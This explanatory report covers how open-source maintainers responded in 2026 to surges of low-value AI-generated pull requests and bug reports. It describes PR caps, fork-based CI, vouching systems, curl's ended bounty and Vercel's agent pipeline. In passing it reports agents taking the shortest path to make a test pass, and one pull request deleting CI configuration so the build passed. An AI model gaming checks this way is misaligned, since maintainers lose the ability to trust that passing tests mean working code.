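A written policy affects only the contributors who read and follow it, so during 2026 many maintainers also changed how their projects take in code. They limited how many pull requests an outsider could have open, moved the tests elsewhere, chose whose work to read first, or stopped accepting outside code.

### How much low-value work arrives

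Maintainers call low-value AI output "slop". In open source, according to RedMonk, it results when someone pastes an issue into ChatGPT and submits the answer without checking that it works. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories for pull requests with terms such as "slop" or "ai spam" in their titles or labels. After removing 173 false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 people in 76 repositories.

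The monthly number of these pull requests rose from 13 in September 2025 to 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, then stayed near that level until the data end in July. Of the total, 97.9% closed without a merge, half of them within about six and a half hours. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in 13.9% of cases, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. The median pull request had one commit and changed two files, the same as in a large collection from before AI coding tools existed, so a size limit would not have kept most of them out.

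The table shows maintainers' ten most common reasons for flagging or closing these pull requests, with failed builds added for comparison. Some pull requests had several reasons.

| Maintainers' reason | All 76 repositories | Without the two most affected |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
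| Had no value for the project | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 | 87 |
| The author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated an open pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 | 56 |
| Build or CI failed | 42 | 40 |

Only about a quarter of the cases (439) had no stated reason, although the study's abstract says most did. Of those 439, 339 came from Hugging Face's Transformers library and Click, a Python library for command-line programs. Those two projects supplied 42% of the data.

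Maintainers cited a failed build as a reason for closing a pull request in only 42 cases. Others may also have failed their checks, since a maintainer closing a pointless change doesn't need to mention the failure. But most of the stated objections were about things a test suite can't decide. In a few cases the contributor had interfered with the checks. One pull request to Uptime Kuma, a monitoring tool, removed the CI configuration to make the build pass.

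The 97.9% is weak evidence about AI-written code in general, because the study selected pull requests by maintainers' verdicts. A maintainer who likes an AI-written change merges it and has no reason to call it slop, so the sample leaves out nearly all the successes. The disclosure figure has a similar bias, since hiding AI use may be what annoyed the maintainer. Some of the flagged contributors may have been inexperienced people who used no AI. But the search also missed every project that closes such pull requests without a label or uses a different word for them, so the 76 repositories are a minimum. Part of the growth may reflect the spread of the word "slop".

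Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about one in four incoming pull requests is low-quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers worried more about burnout than about code quality. Three in four maintainers used AI tools to help vet submissions, and about a quarter had no check for AI-assisted code.

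These are impressions rather than counts, and "low-quality or AI-generated" groups a good AI-written fix with a useless one. The Linux Foundation also appears to have recruited volunteers by offering a discount on its training courses, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

Little AI-written code seems to reach the finished software. RedMonk found that fewer than 1% of about 24,000 commits to 15 critical infrastructure projects in the first half of 2026 were provably machine-written. Counting hidden AI use would raise that figure, perhaps by a lot. Even when maintainers reject nearly all the low-quality submissions, they still lose time identifying them.

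### Apache DataFusion

Apache DataFusion is a Rust library that other programs use to run database queries. Lamb (2026), one of its maintainers, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the project's open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. The number of people opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 in under three hours, and several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days.

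Lamb used to feel that anyone who had learned enough about DataFusion to submit a change deserved a proper review, because the effort showed commitment to the project. Most of the new pull requests almost certainly came from short prompts, with little or no human checking. Lamb found it demotivating to give them more attention than their authors had.

The tests had also become a bottleneck. DataFusion belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects share machines for CI. DataFusion's jobs used to start within a minute or two, but on some days in the autumn they waited more than seven hours. According to DataFusion's contributor guide, the foundation had identified the project as one of its largest users of GitHub's CI service. Each new submission, and each revision an agent pushes after a failure, takes machine time and delays other people's work, even if nobody reads the pull request.

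The project responded by limiting contributors without write access to three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts. These contributors now have to choose which changes matter most, and Lamb uses their choices to decide what to review. The project also declines pull requests from fully autonomous agents, though it accepts AI-assisted work that a person has supervised. A script helps maintainers find prolific authors who probably put little effort into each change. Maintainers close those authors' pull requests sooner if the authors ignore review comments or reply with unedited agent output.

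To reduce the load on shared machines, DataFusion moved most testing to contributors' forks. When someone submits a change from a fork, the main repository runs only a few quick style checks. The Rust tests run in the fork, using the contributor's CI allowance, and a check on the pull request links to the result. Approved changes then enter a merge queue, where GitHub runs the full tests on each change combined with the latest main code before merging it.

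According to the guide, a green run in the fork does not replace the one in the merge queue. The fork's run tests the branch on its own, so it can miss a conflict with recent changes, and it skips the macOS tests. The contributor also controls the fork and could alter what runs there. Reviewers therefore see a less reliable result than before and get the more reliable one only after approving the change, so they will sometimes spend time on code that then fails. In return, the project runs the full tests only on changes that somebody considers worth merging. This also improves security, because a hostile test in the fork runs without access to the foundation's machines.

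CI waiting times fell back to minutes, but the number of open pull requests was still climbing on 1 December, and Lamb doesn't expect that to change. A cap on each account can't stop growth from new accounts. If 100 newcomers open one pull request each, the queue grows by 100 and nobody reaches the limit. The cap may still have slowed the growth, but the project made several changes within a few months, so the totals can't show what each one achieved.

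### Merging on an agent's approval

Lamb warns that as the queue grows, maintainers increasingly approve changes apparently just because a coding agent has approved them, and the quality of the code suffers. Such a pull request can have passing tests and a reviewer's approval even though no person has thought about the change. Lamb now checks approved pull requests before they merge and asks for changes much more often.

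One pull request contained more than 1,200 lines of code and tests for a change in behaviour that was hard to verify. After several rounds of revision, the merged version had 191 lines, and the change was easy to see. In another case, different authors submitted a series of patches for subqueries, which are database queries inside other queries. Each patch added a special case for one kind of query and introduced bugs that gave wrong results for others. A test for the query a patch was meant to fix would presumably have passed. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and began work on a general design.

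Lamb's examples show what a person contributed after other reviewers had been, or could have been, satisfied. In the first case, the code may well have worked from the start, but the maintainers would have had over a thousand extra lines to maintain. Lamb chose the examples to make a point, and they don't measure how much quality has fallen.

### Limits on open pull requests

In June, GitHub (2026) introduced a setting for limits like DataFusion's, partly to reduce unnecessary review and CI work. Maintainers choose how many pull requests a user without write access may have open in a repository, and can exempt contributors they trust. Pull requests that an agent opens for a user count towards that user's limit. In August, GitHub extended the setting to all of an organization's repositories (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Since 28 October, projects have also been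 able to exempt people automatically, based on account age or the number of pull requests they have had merged in the repository.

The results GitHub has published for its pull request limits are testimonials. In *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, Nicholas Tindle of the AutoGPT project says the limit has made the team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, says it keeps submissions to a level the maintainers can cope with. GitHub published these statements in its own announcement within days of the launch, and none gives the number of pull requests or reviews before and after.

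In *SciPy limit the number of open PRs*, Evgeni gives a less favourable report on the limit at SciPy, the scientific computing library. The project allows seven open pull requests, to avoid obstructing regular contributors who lack write access. The limit has gone mostly unnoticed, and Evgeni knows of no harm and no significant benefit from it. It stops only the most extreme cases, and SciPy may not have had a serious problem to begin with. Evgeni suspects a tighter limit would work better but, as an occasional contributor elsewhere, found a limit of one unwelcoming.

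GitHub's limit also applies to each repository or organization separately, so a person with one pull request in each of 300 unrelated projects stays within it. Some job-seekers have a reason to work that way because employers look at candidates' GitHub profiles, as Neil (2026) points out in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*. A job-seeker can ask an AI model to list interesting projects, find problems in them and submit the fixes, without using the software. GitHub is considering controls that work across repositories, but it had not released any when it announced the limits.

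### Vouching and closed projects

Ghostty, a terminal program, moved towards an invitation-only model and began requiring a discussion before accepting code. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, also built Vouch, a system in which people can take part only after trusted maintainers vouch for them. GitHub calls Vouch experimental and compares it with older arrangements such as the Linux kernel's chain of sign-offs.

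tldraw, which makes software for drawing on a shared canvas, went further. In January 2026 it began closing all outside pull requests automatically, whether or not AI had written them. As MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports, the agent framework Flue also refuses outside code but tries to keep the information that comes with it. Flue automatically closes each outside pull request and turns it into an issue if it concerns a bug, or a discussion if it proposes a feature.

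Closing a project to outside code cuts the number of outside changes maintainers have to review. Neither Ghostty nor tldraw seems to have published figures on what happened afterward to its bugs, releases or number of new maintainers. A change in the number of new maintainers would take years to show up.

GitHub lets a project restrict pull requests to collaborators, which prevents strangers from opening them. This is more secure than letting strangers open pull requests and then closing them, because opening one can start a workflow, as it did at Datadog. Even with this restriction, attackers can use issues and comments.

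### curl's two queues

curl has kept its pull requests open and changed how it receives security reports instead. It had paid for vulnerability reports since April 2019, confirming 87 vulnerabilities and paying out more than $100,000. In earlier years, curl had confirmed more than 15% of the reports it received, according to Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*. From 2025 the share fell below 5%. A maintainer who once had to read about seven reports to find a real vulnerability now had to read more than 20. The project stopped paying on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to invent problems.

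By April, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that the project had stopped getting AI slop security reports. Zorz quotes him as saying that it was getting more and more "really good security reports" instead, almost all written with the help of AI. Ending the payments may have driven away people who were guessing for money. But AI models also improved during those months, so some of the same people may have begun to find real faults. Other projects were still struggling in March. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) cites an estimate that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, but that some were now getting hundreds at once. The contrast with curl is weak evidence that ending the payments helped, because curl differs from those projects in many other ways.

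Pull requests had not caused curl the same trouble, because no maintainer needs to spend time on one until it has passed all 200 of the project's CI jobs. This is a sensible use of automated tests, since a failure is usually good evidence that a change isn't ready, and a pass only means that it is ready for a maintainer to review. The vulnerability reports were much harder to handle because CI jobs can't check a written claim, so a person had to investigate each one.

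DataFusion also tested contributors' changes, and still ended up with 500 open pull requests. curl may receive fewer submissions, or its tests may reject more of them. The published accounts don't include the figures needed to tell, such as how many pull requests are abandoned after failing the tests. The method also requires enough machines to run CI on every submission, because maintainers can't ignore even the hopeless ones until the tests have run.

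### Projects that use their own agents

If contributors mostly forward what an agent wrote, maintainers can run an agent themselves instead. Vercel, a web-hosting company, has done this for its AI SDK, a library for building AI features into software. By late June the project had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes the system of specialized agents that the company built to deal with them.

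In July, a user asked for a way to block certain websites from an AI model's search results. One agent classified the request as a feature. Another showed that the feature was missing by writing a small program that tried to use it and failed, then wrote a specification. A third agent wrote the code and ran a real search with Wikipedia blocked. A fourth reviewed the change and rated its risks as low or absent. Grammel then read this record and the code, and merged the change.

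The agents work on material that outsiders wrote, so each runs on an isolated machine that has only the secrets its task needs and can reach only certain network addresses. A team member approves and merges every change. The project still processes issues and pull requests from outsiders.

After a little over four weeks, the agents were writing 25% to 35% of the project's weekly merged pull requests. In July they closed more than 75% of the issues that the project closed. The number of open issues fell from 1,022 to 844, and open bugs fell by about 25%. These figures measure how much work went through the system, but Grammel and Dodds don't report how many merged changes later needed repair, or how often users reopened an issue that an agent had closed. Vercel sells the hosting and isolated machines that the system uses, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the approach as a success.

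Grammel supports the approach, arguing that maintainers can learn how reliable one agent with one set of instructions is at one kind of task. They can't do this with a stranger's agent, whose model and instructions may be different every time. But a known agent can repeat the same mistake across many changes, and an agent that reviews another agent's work may miss the same errors the first one did.

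The web framework Astro uses agents in a similar way. Its creator, Fred Schott, told MacManus that the system also asks the user who reported a problem to verify the suggested fix before any maintainer looks at it. This gives the project a test oracle that the agent didn't write. If the weather project did the same, the person who reported the crash would see a January average of 0 degrees for the station with the broken thermometer, and might well object.

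### A favourable experience at SwiftTerm

Some maintainers welcome the new contributions. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for adding terminal windows to apps, and estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of its pull requests. Early on, AI-made changes in people's forks were often fundamentally wrong and hid deeper bugs. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) writes that AI-assisted fixes have gone from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right over the past year. Users who would once have only complained now send detailed patches.

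De Icaza says many agents still take the shortest path to making a test pass without considering the rest of the library, and so has both Claude and ChatGPT review each patch before reading it closely. These reviews routinely find design flaws and rare side effects. De Icaza passes the findings on to the contributor, or finishes the work if the contributor has disappeared. The favourable results therefore depend on an expert who pays for the reviews and is willing to repair other people's code.

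This is one person's impression of one project, but it doesn't necessarily contradict Lamb's. De Icaza sees each pull request as evidence that a user ran into a real problem. Many of DataFusion's pull requests came from accounts that were submitting changes to dozens of projects and whose owners had probably never used DataFusion. SwiftTerm also seems to receive few enough submissions for one maintainer to handle.

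The two situations call for different rules, and a rule designed for the worse one can keep out good work. De Icaza's team had 60 to 80 tested improvements to the Godot game engine and submitted one small bug fix as a trial. De Icaza disclosed using AI, and the project rejected the fix for breaking its rules. The other improvements are likely to stay in the team's private copy. Godot says it has been overwhelmed for years by pull requests, especially from new contributors, and has few people qualified to review them. AI-generated contributions have made this worse.

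### Judging the sender instead of the code

De Icaza thinks maintainers should ask whether contributors understand the problem, have tested the fix and can discuss it, rather than what tools they used. A related objection to many of the new measures is that they judge the sender and not the code. This objection applies more to vouching and closure, which exclude people before anyone has looked at their work. A limit of three affects every outsider equally unless the project exempts some people, and curl's requirement to pass 200 jobs doesn't depend on who submitted the change.

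These changes mainly burden newcomers. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, gives priority to people who use the software, people who have contributed before, changes that other contributors have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. Lamb admits that this makes it harder for newcomers to build the record that would earn them priority, but trusts that motivated people will find a way. GitHub also accepts that restrictions can fall hardest on well-meaning first-time contributors. A bot at Transformers treats a new account as one reason to flag a pull request, which can affect honest beginners too.

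Reading everyone's work in order of arrival has drawbacks for people too. Before adopting this plan, Lamb often took weeks to get back to established contributors because new pull requests kept arriving. Reviewers who can't read everything have to choose what to read, and a person's record is one of the few things they can check before opening the code.

But a track record is easier to produce than it used to be. Neil describes a contributor whose account had been almost inactive from late 2018 until a couple of weeks earlier. A rule based on account age would let that person through. An agent can also supply the merged pull requests that earn an exemption. If maintainers rely on these signals, people will have more reason to manufacture them.

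Even a contributor with a genuine record can be hostile. Jia Tan, the maintainer who planted the XZ backdoor, would have passed every test of reputation described here. Chiang argues that limits on outsiders solve the problem of volume but not of trust, because attackers who tamper with widely used software mostly work through accounts that a project already trusts. Chiang worries that projects will mistake the limits for a security measure.

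The objection is therefore strongest when a project uses reputation to decide what to merge, because that can let in a bad change. It is weaker when reputation only determines what maintainers read first, since a mistake there delays a good change. DataFusion partly separates the two decisions, as an approved change must still pass the full tests in the merge queue. A project could also set aside some review time for randomly chosen pull requests from newcomers. This would give people without a record a way in and, over time, show maintainers how much worse, if at all, newcomers' changes are than those from known contributors.
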